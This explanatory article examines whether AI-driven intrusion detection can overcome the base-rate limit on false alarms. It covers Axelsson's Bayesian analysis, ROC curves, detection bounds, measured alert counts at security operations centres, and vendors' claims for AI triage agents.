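# Can AI-driven intrusion detection overcome the base-rate limit on false alarms?

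## What is intrusion detection, and what counts as a false alarm?

Intrusion detection means watching computers and networks for signs that someone has broken in or is trying to. The usual definitions come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007) defines an intrusion detection system as software that automates this watching, and an alert as the notice it sends to the people in charge when it finds something notable. Such software was already standard on large networks by 2003, when Lennon summarised the state of the field in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*.

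Intrusion detection systems have always raised many false alarms. In a paper first presented in 1999, Stefan Axelsson, working at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, showed that when attacks are rare enough, even a very accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. Whether AI changes that depends partly on what people mean by "false alarm", which varies.

### From a log entry to a decision

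Suppose a company's login server accepts a payroll clerk's password at 03:12 from an internet address in a country where that account has never signed in before. The server logs the time, account and address. This log entry is an event, meaning one unit of recorded activity that a detector can judge. Nobody reads it, because the company's machines produce far more entries than staff could read.

Software picks it up instead. Programs that watch network traffic are called sensors, and programs that watch a single machine are usually called agents (these are different from the AI agents discussed later). Both send what they find to a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which collects logs and alerts from across the organisation and matches them against each other. The SIEM might connect the clerk's login with three failed attempts on other accounts from the same address.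 It also contains detection rules, one of which raises an alert whenever an account signs in from a country it has not signed in from before.

The alert goes to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's alerts and responds to them, which MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022) calls the "operational focal point for incident detection, analysis, and response". Many SOCs work in tiers. In the online checklist *Security Operations*, tier 1 analysts make the first decision on each alert and weed out false ones, tier 2 analysts investigate the rest and contain the damage, and tier 3 analysts hunt for attacks that raised no alert. In a small team, the tiers may be people who sit next to each other. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied a SOC with nine members, which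 is a common size.

That first decision, called triage, is whether to dismiss the alert or escalate it for investigation. An alert usually gives few details, so the analyst has to find out whether the clerk is travelling, whether the laptop was the clerk's usual one, and what the account did after the login. A phone call may settle it. If the investigation finds a thief, the attack counts as one incident, however many alerts it raised.

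A single break-in can set off many alerts, so counting alerts can greatly overstate the number of attacks. Yang and colleagues reconstructed a break-in of November 2021 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. At 03:42 an attacker got into a server through a misconfigured database, and two minutes later downloaded three files to it. The attacker then used the server to scan other machines and guess passwords. Their timeline lists 1,100 alerts about the server, 1,069 of them from a single run of login attempts, and just one about the attacker's address.

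An attack can also succeed because people fail to act on a correct alarm. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) describes the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the US retailer Target. A newly installed detection tool spotted the malware, and the SOC in Bangalore passed the alarm on to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The tool could have deleted the malicious file automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that feature off. Most SOCs avoid this kind of automatic action because a false alarm could then shut down something the business needs.

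### Signatures, anomalies and learned models

Detectors differ in what they compare an event with. Signature detection compares it with patterns of known attacks. NIST's guide gives the example of an email with the subject "Free pictures!" and an attachment named freepics.exe, both signs of a known piece of malware. This method works very well on known threats but badly on new ones. If an attacker renames the attachment freepics2.exe, the pattern no longer matches.

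Anomaly detection compares an event with a profile of normal activity, such as the usual number of failed logins on a machine, and raises an alert when the difference is large. It can catch an attack nobody has seen before, but it also raises alerts on harmless activity that is unusual. NIST gives the example of a maintenance job that moves very large files once a month. If the job did not run while the software was building its profile, it will look like an intrusion when it does. Signatures can also cause false alarms. Lennon mentions some so loose that they fire on a common word like "help" near the start of a connection.

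In both signature and anomaly detection, a person can write the detector's dividing line as a rule, or a model can learn it from data. The clerk's alert came from a hand-written rule, but it is anomaly detection because the rule looks for a departure from the account's own history. A model can learn from labelled examples of past attacks, which makes it something like a looser, more general signature, or from ordinary activity alone. Vendors who describe a product as "AI-driven" may mean any of these, or a large language model that reads alerts raised by another detector.

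### Four outcomes and four rates

Any detector's judgment of an event has four possible outcomes, since the event may or may not be part of an attack and the detector may or may not flag it. In a hypothetical example, a network records 10,000 events in one day, 100 of which are parts of attacks.

| | Attack events | Harmless events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 80 (true positives) | 120 (false positives) | 200 |
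| No alert | 20 (false negatives) | 9,780 (true negatives) | 9,800 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Most of the argument about intrusion detection runs on four ratios from this table:

- The base rate is the share of all events that belong to attacks: 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. On real networks it is usually far lower.
- The detection rate, also known as recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of attack events that the detector flags: 80 out of 100, or 80%.
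- The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless events that it flags: 120 out of 9,900, or about 1.2%.
- Precision is the share of alerts that are real: 80 out of 200, or 40%. Axelsson's name for it is the Bayesian detection rate.

An engineer can measure the detection rate and the false-alarm rate in a laboratory by running the detector on known attacks and known harmless activity. The analyst's work depends on precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks. Precision depends on both of these rates and on the base rate of attacks, which the engineer can't measure in a laboratory.

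Overall accuracy, the share of all events judged correctly, is nearly useless here. The detector in the table gets 9,860 events right, for an accuracy of 98.6%, but a detector that never raised an alert would score 99%.

A more sensitive detector catches more attacks but also flags more harmless events, so its detection rate and false-alarm rate rise together. According to NIST's guide, no product can eliminate both missed attacks and false alarms, and in most cases reducing one increases the other. Many organisations accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer attacks. A detection rate therefore means little without the matching false-alarm rate. Lennon warns testers to measure both with the detector on the same settings, since a vendor could otherwise quote the detection rate from a sensitive setting and the false-alarm rate from a less sensitive one.

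Published studies use "false-alarm rate" in two senses. It can mean the share of harmless events that set off an alarm, as above, or the share of alarms that are false, which is 100% minus the precision. For the detector in the table, the first figure is 1.2% and the second is 60%. Even Axelsson uses both. The pages of the 2000 version that Beznosov (2012), in *Intrusion Detection*, reproduced for a university course define the false-alarm rate in terms of harmless activity, but on the next page Axelsson writes of "a 50% false alarm rate of a total 100 alarms", which must mean that 50 of the 100 alarms are false. On the example network, with its million records a day, a 50% rate in the defined sense would be half a million false alarms daily. As a rough guide, a figure in the tens of percent is nearly always a share of alarms, and a tiny fraction of a percent is nearly always a share of harmless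 events.

### When is an alert false?

Somebody has to decide which column of the table an event belongs in, which is harder than the table makes it look. The payroll clerk's alert, for example, could end in four different ways.

An alert that a clerk has logged in from abroad at night could have any of four explanations. A thief may have used the clerk's password to get in and copy the salary files. Yang and colleagues would class this as a true attack, because the attacker succeeded or did damage. If the thief had the right password but gave up when the system also demanded a code from the clerk's phone, the login was an attack attempt, which is malicious but unsuccessful. The clerk may instead have been at a conference abroad and logged in to check something. Analysts call this a benign trigger, because the rule matched what its writer meant it to match but the activity was innocent. Finally,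 the clerk may have been at home, and the software placed the login in the wrong country because it looked up the address in an out-of-date table. This is a detector error, the only one of the four cases in which the alert was factually wrong.

Researchers define false alarms differently. Lennon defines a false alarm as an alert caused by normal, non-malicious traffic, including traffic from an organisation's own network-management tools. By that definition, an alert about the sleepless clerk is a false alarm. Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners in security operations centres and found that analysts distinguish false alarms from correct alerts that need no action. In their example, an alert correctly reports an old, vulnerable version of Java on a machine, but the organisation has knowingly left it alone because other systems depend on it, so the analyst ignores the alert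 every time.

People also disagree about whether alerts about failed attacks are false alarms. An earlier group of researchers labelled them "irrelevant positives", since the attack did not achieve its aim. Alahmadi and colleagues reply that these alerts still come from malicious activity, unlike alerts about the Java machine. Both views seem reasonable, and which one fits depends on the network. On a server open to the whole internet, one more failed password guess is not worth investigating. But if an attacker enters the correct password for the payroll system and fails at the last step, the password has leaked and someone should change it right away.

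The definition of a "real" alert can affect precision more than any difference between products. For example, a system might raise 100 alerts, of which 1 is a true attack, 29 are attempts, 50 are benign triggers and 20 are detector errors. Precision is 80% if "real" means that the rule matched what it was written to match, 30% if it means that somebody malicious was behind the event, and 1% if it means that an attacker got in. A vendor has an incentive to quote the 80% figure, while an analyst who has to check all 100 alerts may feel that 1% is nearer the truth.

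The term "false positive" has confused researchers as well. An interview study with 18 SOC members found, surprisingly, that they did not regard false positives as much of a problem, even though they complained about the number of alerts. Alahmadi and colleagues followed up to find out why. Practitioners attributed most of the supposed false positives to benign triggers, which they saw as correct reports of activity that did not matter in their organisation. The distinction matters for AI because the remedies differ. A better model of attacks could remove detector errors, but it will not recognise a benign trigger without information about the organisation, such as the fact that a clerk is at a conference.

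### The promise of an empty queue

Several companies now say that AI can take over this sorting. They sell language-model agents, which are large language models that can query logs and other tools before giving a verdict. Such an agent can look up the clerk's travel plans, much as an analyst would. Elastic, which sells a SIEM, makes one of the boldest promises. In August 2026 its general manager of security, Mike Nichols, described a goal named Alert Zero, in which agents and analysts together shrink the queue "so only validated, legitimate attacks remain", in the words of SiliconANGLE's *Elastic targets AI-powered SOC with Alert Zero to eliminate alert fatigue* (2026). Nichols compared analysts' current work to detectives writing traffic tickets all day. Elastic sponsored the broadcast segment that the article covers.

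Elastic released AlertZero as a technical preview on 23 November, according to Daws (2026) in *Elastic launches AlertZero AI workers for SoC teams*. In *Journey to AlertZero*, Elastic concedes that the alert queue will not always be at zero and that some alerts will still need a person. The software can close alerts without human approval, but only if the customer turns that feature on, and Elastic advises those customers to monitor missed attacks more closely than the size of the queue. Elastic also tests the software internally, where its security staff found the agents right only about 60% of the time when they had little more than the alert to go on. More context raised this to 92%, and the staff now let AI close 12% of cases alone. These accuracy figures don't show how many of the remaining 8% are real attacks.

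Others doubt that speed and fluency are enough. In *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, Vuksan (2026) uses the breach of the phone-software company 3CX to argue that "fast AI security verdicts need stronger evidence" before agents close alerts. Forrester's *The “Autonomous SOC” Is A Pipe Dream* made an older objection, that machines lack human ingenuity and so could never run a security operations center (SOC) alone. That objection has weakened as models have improved, but the base-rate objection has not, because it does not depend on machines lacking intelligence.

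An AI that sorts alerts is itself a detector, with its own base rate, detection rate and false-alarm rate. It judges alerts instead of log entries. To leave mostly real attacks in the queue, it must dismiss almost every harmless alert. It must also keep the alerts for real attacks, such as a thief in the payroll system, because no analyst will look at an alert the AI has closed.

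## Why does an accurate detector still raise mostly false alarms?

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) uses a medical test to explain the problem. Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 10,000, and a test for it is 99% accurate, meaning that it is positive for 99% of people who have the disease and negative for 99% of people who don't. If a patient tests positive, how likely is the patient to be ill?

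Suppose 100 people in a million have a disease, and a test detects 99 of them. The test also wrongly comes out positive for 1% of the 999,900 healthy people, which is 9,999 people. Only 99 of the 10,098 positive results are correct, so a person who tests positive has about a 1% chance of having the disease, far lower than most people guess.

People who get this wrong hear "99% accurate" and forget how rare the disease is. Statisticians call this mistake the base-rate fallacy, and Axelsson admitted that the answer had surprised him too. The test is still useful because a positive result raises the patient's chance of being ill from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. But the starting chance was so low that the patient is still probably healthy.

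### Bayes' theorem on a small network

Bayes' theorem turns this head count into a formula. Write I for "this event belongs to an intrusion" and A for "the detector raises an alarm". The symbol P(A|I) means the chance of A given I, which is the detection rate. P(I) is the base rate, P(A|not I) is the false-alarm rate, and precision is:

P(I|A) = P(I) × P(A|I) / [ P(I) × P(A|I) + P(not I) × P(A|not I) ]

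The numerator is the share of all events that are attacks and raise an alarm. The denominator adds the share that are harmless but also raise one, so the formula gives real alarms divided by all alarms.

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), the longer version of the paper, applies the formula to an imaginary small site with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. Such a site could produce 1,000,000 audit records, or entries in the operating system's security log, each day. Axelsson assumes two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in 10 records, an estimate taken from an earlier study of intrusion logs on Sun computers. So 20 records in a million belong to attacks, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. He treats every 10 records as one event, so the detector must judge 100,000 events a day, 2 of which are attacks.

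| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 1 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 1.4 | 1 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 10 | 17% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 100 | 2% |

The detector in the bottom row catches every attack and correctly classifies 99.9% of harmless events, yet 98% of its alarms are false. It would meet a limit of 100 false alarms a day, which one person might just manage to check. But Axelsson thought that with 2% precision "no one will care less when the alarm goes off".

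Raising the detection rate from 70% to 100% increases precision by only 8 percentage points, because there are just two attacks a day to catch, while each of the 99,998 harmless events a day could trigger a false alarm. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited by its ability to suppress false alarms, not its ability to recognise attacks.

He also calculated the chance that an event is harmless when no alarm goes off. It is close to 100% whatever the detection rate, and would still be 99.998% with the detector switched off.

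Axelsson did not expect attacks to become a larger share of events. Faster computers would produce more records, and he doubted that attacks would increase as quickly. If attacks ever became common enough to remove the base-rate limit, say 30% of all events, they would be a much more serious problem than false alarms.

### The same calculation as odds

Bayes' theorem is easier to use when it is written in odds. The odds that an alarm is real equal the odds before the alarm multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate:

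odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio

For the medical test, the odds of illness before the test are 1 to 9,999, and the likelihood ratio is 99% divided by 1%, or 99. The odds after a positive result are therefore 99 to 9,999, or 1 to 101.

On Axelsson's network, the odds that an event is part of an attack are 2 to 99,998, or about 1 to 50,000, before the detector examines it. For half of the alarms to be real, the odds after an alarm must be 1 to 1. The detector must therefore be about 50,000 times as likely to flag an attack event as a harmless one, a factor called the likelihood ratio. For 90% precision, the odds must be 9 to 1 and the ratio about 450,000. A detector with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate has a ratio of only 99.

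This form separates the likelihood ratio, which depends on the detector, from the prior odds, which depend on the network. If attacks are ten times rarer, the detector needs a likelihood ratio ten times larger for the same precision. The two intrusions a day in the example were attempts, most of which would presumably fail. If the operator of a site of the same size wanted to detect only successful break-ins, and there was one a year, the base rate would be 1 in 36.5 million. The detector would then need a likelihood ratio of about 36.5 million for half of its alarms to be real.

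The well-known false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 applies to one hypothetical office, and other networks may need a lower rate or tolerate a higher one. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) makes the same point about current research, noting that the arithmetic does not give one acceptable false-alarm rate for all networks and that a rate measured on a benchmark may not hold on a real network.

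Low precision may also be worth accepting. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a model that looks for malicious commands, which are hard to tell from ordinary ones because these attackers use the computer's own legitimate tools. The model produced far more false positives than its developers expected, which they later attributed to the base rate. They still preferred having analysts review the false alarms to making the model stricter and risking a missed attack.

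Bayes' theorem gives a detector's precision, but whether that precision is good enough depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. In an example from the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), 1 item in a million is a "needle", a false alarm costs 100, and finding a needle earns 1,000,000. The best policy is to flag any item whose chance of being a needle is above about 1 in 10,000. Nearly all alarms for items just above that threshold will be false, but they are still worth raising.

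### How detectors of the 1990s compared

Axelsson checked whether real detectors came close to what his network needed, which he set at a detection rate of 70% with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. He compared this requirement with three sets of published results, using the most favorable figures where a study gave a range.

The oldest results came from Helman and Liepins (1993), in *Statistical Foundations of Audit Trail Analysis for the Detection of Computer Misuse*. They tested two detectors. One was based on how often similar activity had occurred in the past. The other, Wisdom and Sense from Los Alamos National Laboratory, generated statistical rules from historical records. Both had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high.

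In *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls* (1999), Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter studied system calls, the requests that a running program makes to the operating system, such as to open or read a file. They recorded the normal order of these calls for several Unix programs and flagged unusual sequences. Most of their methods could detect about 97% of the intrusions, and two came close to meeting Axelsson's limit on false alarms.

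This near miss looks better than it was because Warrender and colleagues counted detections and false positives differently. They counted an intrusion as detected if the warning signal passed its threshold at any point during the attack, but they measured false positives as a share of all the short sequences they checked. One of their programs, a screen lock, made 16 million system calls in two days. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, that program alone would have produced about 160 false positives, although many might have come in clusters that an analyst could dismiss together.

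The third set of results came from a contest run for the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Lippmann, Fried and colleagues, describes how the organisers simulated the network traffic of a small Air Force base and launched more than 300 attacks against it. Six research groups tuned their systems on seven weeks of labelled data, then looked for attacks in two weeks of unlabelled data. With 10 false alarms a day, the best systems caught between 63% and 93% of the attacks already in the training data, but missed about half of the new ones in the most damaging categories.

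Ten false alarms a day was a good result on that test. The test data contained 120 attacks over ten days, or 12 a day, among about 66,000 normal sessions a day. If a system caught 80% of those attacks, roughly half of its alarms would be real. On Axelsson's network, with 2 attacks among 100,000 events, the same system would raise about 15 false alarms a day and 1.6 real ones. Only about 10% of its alarms would be real, even though the detector had not changed.

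One DARPA entrant came close to the required performance. Axelsson could not identify it because the organisers had withheld the names, and US export restrictions kept him from checking the data. He doubted that the simulated traffic was varied enough to test false alarms properly. Several of the other systems in the three studies had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, so on his network between about 1 alarm in 10 and 1 in 1,000 would have been real.

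Axelsson judged that anomaly detection had a long way to go and that the outlook for signature detection was less clear. This was milder than the 1999 version, in which he doubted that even rule-based detectors could meet the requirement. The contrast between the two methods also seems too sharp. Warrender and colleagues came close to meeting the requirement with anomaly detection, using models that learned only normal behaviour.

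More than twenty years later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found that progress had been slow. Most machine-learning detectors that did not rely on signatures still had false-alarm rates of around 1 in 100, and only rare exceptions reached 1 in 1,000. On Axelsson's network, a rate of 1 in 100 means about 1,000 false alarms a day for 2 real ones. The published figures were hard to compare because the "false alarm rate" in some papers included missed attacks.

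### The ROC curve

A detector usually gives each event a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. These curves came from the study of signal detection, and Lippmann and colleagues presented the use of them in the DARPA contest as new for intrusion detection.

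Every ROC curve starts at the bottom left corner, where the detector flags nothing and both its detection rate and false alarm rate are zero. It ends at the top right, where the detector flags everything, so it catches every attack but also raises a false alarm on all harmless activity. Random guessing produces a straight diagonal between these corners, while a good detector's curve rises steeply above it towards the top left.

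An engineer can also choose at random between two settings for each event. This can give any point on the straight line between them, so a well-made curve should never dip below a line joining two of its points. Where a curve does dip, random switching would work better than the detector's settings there.

When attacks are rare, almost all of the curve plotting detection rate against false-alarm rate is irrelevant. On a chart 10 centimetres wide, the part with false-alarm rates up to 1 in 100,000 would be a thousandth of a millimetre across. Many researchers still summarise a detector by the area under the whole curve, where 100% is perfect and 50% is no better than guessing. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* warns against relying on this number and shows two curves with the same area. With the false-alarm rate held below 10%, one reaches a detection rate of 80% and the other only 50%.

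### What a better model can and cannot change

Bayes' theorem allows a detector to have a very low false-alarm rate. If every attack left a trace that harmless activity never leaves, a detector could look for that trace and raise no false alarms, however rare attacks were. For a given base rate, the theorem determines the likelihood ratio a detector needs to reach a given precision. Whether any detector can reach that ratio depends on how much attacks and harmless events resemble each other in the data.

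An event's likelihood ratio is the probability that an attack would produce the observed evidence, divided by the probability that harmless activity would. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, from the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, states that flagging the events with the highest ratios detects as many attacks as any rule can using the same evidence, at any given false-alarm rate. There is therefore a best possible ROC curve, which depends on the data and not on the model.

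*Patterns, predictions, and actions* gives a simple model in which the evidence about each event is a single number. For harmless events the numbers form a bell curve around 0, and for attacks they form a bell curve of the same width around a higher value. The further apart the two curves are, the less they overlap. The table applies this model to Axelsson's network and gives the best that any detector could do if half of its alarms had to be real.

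| Distance between the two averages (standard deviations) | Area under the best ROC curve | Attacks caught with 50% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98.3% | 3% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 37% |
| 5 | 99.98% | 80% |
| 6 | 99.999% | 97% |

In the top row, the area under the curve is 98.3%, which would look very good in a research paper. But the detector can reach 50% precision only if it is so strict that it misses 97% of attacks. In the bottom row, attacks are just as rare, but the detector can catch nearly all of them at the same precision because the attack and normal data hardly overlap.

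If a thief with the right password and the payroll clerk at a conference would produce exactly the same log entry, the two cases overlap completely, and no model of any size can tell them apart from that entry. The two cases may look quite different if the model also has a record of which laptop made the connection, or of the clerk's travel bookings. A better model reading the same log entry can get closer to the best possible ROC curve for that entry but can't pass it. An agent that looks up the travel bookings has more data, so its best possible curve may be much better.

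Helman and Liepins had proved a version of this for computer security in 1993. They modeled computer activity as coming from two random processes, one legitimate and one not, and showed that the difference between these processes limits any detector's accuracy. They also found that real detectors can fall far short of that limit. More historical data usually helps, and so does carefully choosing which details to record, but they proved that finding the best choice is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for large problems.

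*Bounding Neyman-Pearson Region with f-Divergences* (Mullhaupt and Peng, 2025) recovers a well-known lower bound on a detector's errors. The false-alarm rate plus the share of attacks missed is at least 1 minus the total variation distance between attack data and harmless data. This distance is 0 if attacks and harmless events look identical and 1 if they never overlap. If it is 0.9, the two error rates must add up to at least 10%. The bound does not depend on the base rate, so it would be the same if half of all events were attacks.

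That bound weights the two error rates equally, so it is a poor guide when attacks are rare. On Axelsson's network, raising the false-alarm rate by one percentage point adds 1,000 false alarms a day, while raising the share of missed attacks by one point adds 0.02 missed attacks a day. Mullhaupt and Peng also derive bounds that give false alarms more weight. The base rate determines the appropriate weight, which is about 50,000 here.

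Nobody knows exactly how much real attacks and real harmless activity overlap. Axelsson pointed out that anyone who knew both distributions could build an optimal detector and tell when intrusion detection was impossible rather than just difficult. Early evidence suggests that the data often matter more than the model. Warrender and colleagues compared simple lists of normal call sequences with hidden Markov models, a more powerful kind of statistical model. On their largest data set, the Markov models took about two months to train and the other methods a few hours. Results varied more between programs than between methods, and they concluded that the simpler methods were probably enough. However, these models were tiny by today's standards, and far larger ones could pick up patterns that all of them missed.

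### What the calculation assumes

The formula is certain, but Axelsson described the probabilities he put into it as subjective and hoped somebody would measure them. The same uncertainty applies to his figures of two intrusions a day and ten records per intrusion, and to his guess that staff would tolerate no more than about half of all alarms being false. If attack attempts were ten times as common as he assumed, the false-alarm rate could be ten times as high for the same precision.

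He also treated detection as a yes-or-no question about intrusions in general, but some kinds are much easier to detect than others. In the DARPA contest, two systems found almost 90% of the probes (scans of a network for weak points) with very few false alarms. But no system found more than 35% of the attacks in which an outsider gained access to a machine. A detector could therefore have a good average detection rate while missing the attacks that matter most.

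The choice of what counts as one event affects the result even more. Axelsson acknowledged that ten records was a convenient unit and that different attacks probably call for different units. A thief who uses a stolen account for weeks leaves far more than ten records, which gives a detector more evidence. A detector might also judge whole incidents instead of single events.

Erbacher shows how much the choice of unit can raise the number of false alarms. He took a network that received 2.5 terabytes of data a day, a figure from 2011, and supposed that a detector judged every packet, the small unit in which networks send data. That makes about 120 million judgments an hour. If 0.37% of packets produced false positives, there would be about 443,000 false alarms an hour. At 12 alerts per analyst per hour, the organisation would need nearly 37,000 analysts on each shift, largely because the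 detector makes so many judgments. No organisation would work like this, and Erbacher notes that judging whole sessions causes less trouble.

Axelsson left open whether intrusion detection could succeed. He wrote that much work remained before anyone could show that detectors would meet real-world expectations, and just as much before anyone could prove they would not.

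## How rare are real attacks among alerts, and is AI changing that?

Axelsson hoped that somebody would measure how often real intrusions happen. Several research teams have since done something close to that by counting the alerts in working security operations centres and identifying which came from attacks.

On the networks that researchers have measured, real attacks are about as rare among alerts as among the raw events Axelsson considered. They ought to be much more common among alerts, because an alert has already passed through one detector. Axelsson assumed that 1 event in 50,000 belonged to an attempted intrusion. At one large security provider, 1 alert in 85,000 came from a successful intrusion.

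### Four years of alerts at a supercomputing centre

The most detailed count comes from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois, where the November 2021 database break-in happened. Yang and colleagues obtained 115,617,526 alerts that its network monitoring tool, Zeek, raised between April 2018 and July 2022. They compared these with the reports the centre's analysts wrote after each successful attack.

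Zeek raised about 134,000 alerts a day until August 2020, with a surge in early 2018 when a new variant of Mirai, a network of hijacked devices, scanned the centre's machines. From December 2020 the average was just under 25,000 a day. By then the centre had improved its rules and installed a system that automatically blocked the addresses behind certain alerts. That system handled 45% of alerts, leaving about 13,800 a day for a team of nine, or more than 1,500 each.

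Yang and colleagues sorted the 14.4 million alerts from the second period by cause.

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Attack attempts | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

Almost all of the 0.01% comes from one intruder. The centre suffered three successful attacks in this period, and the database break-in produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts linked to them. Another attack, in which outsiders used an open port to flood other networks with traffic, produced 12, and an insider who mined Bitcoin on the centre's computers produced 1. Without the break-in, the share would have been 13 in 14.4 million, or less than one in a million. The share of alerts that come from real attacks therefore depends on how many alerts each attack triggers as well as on the number of attacks.

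The figures in the other rows are also less precise than they look. The researchers counted an alert as an attack attempt only if the automatic system had blocked the address and they found no innocent explanation, so 27% is a minimum. Nearly all of these alerts (97%) were for scanning, which means checking many machines for an opening. They came from 721,169 addresses around the world, most of them active for a single day. The most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the blocking system.

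The researchers went through every category of alert with two of the centre's analysts to find the benign triggers. About 2.7 million alerts came from outside firms the centre had hired to test its defences, mostly as they looked for a serious flaw in the widely used Log4j software. Another 2.6 million were about logging failures unrelated to attacks. A further 1.4 million occurred because the centre hosts websites for partner organisations under outside names, which a rule can mistake for a hijacked machine.

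Nobody could explain the remaining 24%. These alerts may include further failed attempts and innocent activity, but also attacks the team missed. If just 1 in 1,000 came from a missed attack, the share of alerts tied to true attacks would be four times as large.

Network alerts failed to reveal 4 of the centre's 11 successful attacks over the four years. In all four, the attacker was using a legitimate user's account. Users noticed two of the cases, and other people or tools found the rest. Researchers log in to NCSA from all over the world, so an attacker with a working password looks much like a scientist abroad, and there was little in the network traffic for a rule to match. One of the four attackers had installed software to mine cryptocurrency. The team then wrote a rule to detect this, which later caught the Bitcoin miner with a single alert on a day when Zeek raised 24,921.

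Yang and colleagues call their dataset biased and do not expect the numbers to hold everywhere. NCSA deliberately leaves part of its network open to outside researchers, while a company would normally have a strict firewall and so see fewer scans. The data also cover only one tool, and the researchers had no access to the centre's other sources of alerts, such as software on individual machines.

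### Where the "99%" comes from

The figure "99% false positives" in the title of the interview study by Alahmadi and colleagues comes from a remark by one lead analyst, not from a measurement. The analyst, at a British company that monitors other organisations' networks, said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives," and added that staff still had to look at them.

Alahmadi and colleagues attribute most of that 99% to benign triggers, based on what other interviewees told them, particularly an incident responder at a Bulgarian provider. This interpretation is reasonable, but nobody checked it against the British company's alarms.

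One interviewee's example shows how hard these alarms are to classify. A customer sold fold-down tables, known as drop tables. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to destroy data, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. The analysts could not switch the rule off, because a real attack would contain the same words. The alarm was a benign trigger, because the software correctly matched the words in its rule, but it was also a detector error, because the software identified a sale as an attack.

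The same researchers surveyed 20 practitioners, ten of whom estimated how many of the alerts they handled were legitimate. One said 1 in 100 and another said 50 in 200, both far above the 0.01% at NCSA. Part of the difference is probably that software had discarded many alerts before these people saw the rest, and some of them may have counted failed attacks as real. The share is also higher than at NCSA in queues that people have already filtered. In one set of emails that employees had reported as phishing, 11.9% were malicious.

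### Alerts at companies that monitor other networks

A managed security provider monitors many customers' networks, so it sees more successful attacks than a single organisation does. In *Ruling the Rules*, Vermeer, Van Eeten and Gañán (2022) studied nine years of alerts at one such provider, from mid-2009 to mid-2018. The provider was Fox-IT, according to NCC Group's blog post about the research, which is also titled *Ruling the Rules*.

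Its sensors raised 62.3 million alerts on hundreds of networks. Analysts considered 735,262 of them (1.2%) worth investigating and grouped these into about 150,000 incidents. They judged that 13,589 incidents, containing 157,388 alerts (0.25% of the total), carried some risk to the customer. Only 106 incidents, containing 734 alerts, were successful hacks, in which the attacker got in before the analysts could stop the attack.

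Of the provider's roughly 130,000 detection rules, about 85% never raised an alert, while 672 produced 80% of the alerts. Analysts had investigated alerts from only 89 of those 672 rules. The researchers examined 50 of the noisy rules and found that roughly half were meant to detect scanning or attempts to exploit known flaws, which happen all the time. Others raised no alerts for months until some event triggered them thousands of times in a day.

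The provider's own rules did better than the ones it bought. They made up about 3% of the rules but appeared in 27% of the incidents that analysts confirmed as genuine. Vermeer and colleagues report an average precision of 74% for these rules, against 68% and 65% for those from the two commercial suppliers. These precision figures are much higher than the other numbers because they cover only the incidents that analysts had chosen to investigate, which leaves out nearly 99% of alerts.

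A later study, *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen, Zambon and colleagues, 2025), found much the same thing in about 30 million alerts from two customers of a commercial SOC over 390 days from June 2022. The SOC reported 42 incidents in that time, or about one for every 700,000 alerts. It counted an incident only if at least one step of an attack succeeded. The study included alerts from rules that the SOC had switched off for being too noisy, so the SOC's analysts would have seen far fewer than 30 million.

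One of the noisy rules in this study looked for visits to the administrator's page of ColdFusion, a program for building websites. Most of its false alarms concerned machines that did not run ColdFusion and so could not be vulnerable. The rule also did not check the server's reply, which would have shown whether the visitor got in. A small change to the rule would have removed many of these alerts without any AI. Another rule, last updated in 2014, hardly ever fired but still helped to catch an infection. It was written for different malware that contacted its operators in a similar way.

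The SOC told the researchers that, judging from its contact with customers, it had missed no incidents. This is weak evidence, since a customer may not know about an intruder either.

The size of an alert queue also reflects how much a team can handle. In *Alert Alchemy* (Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues, 2023), 17 people who write or manage detection rules at nine organisations described how they judge those rules. All 17 mentioned the number of alerts a rule raises, and 16 mentioned false positives, but only 3 mentioned missed attacks. One team recalled a supplier's rule that raised an alert whenever a computer used an outdated file-sharing protocol. Attackers can exploit that protocol, but many companies still relied on it, and one analyst said the rule "broke everything". Teams quickly remove rules like this, but they see no sign of trouble when a rule misses attacks.

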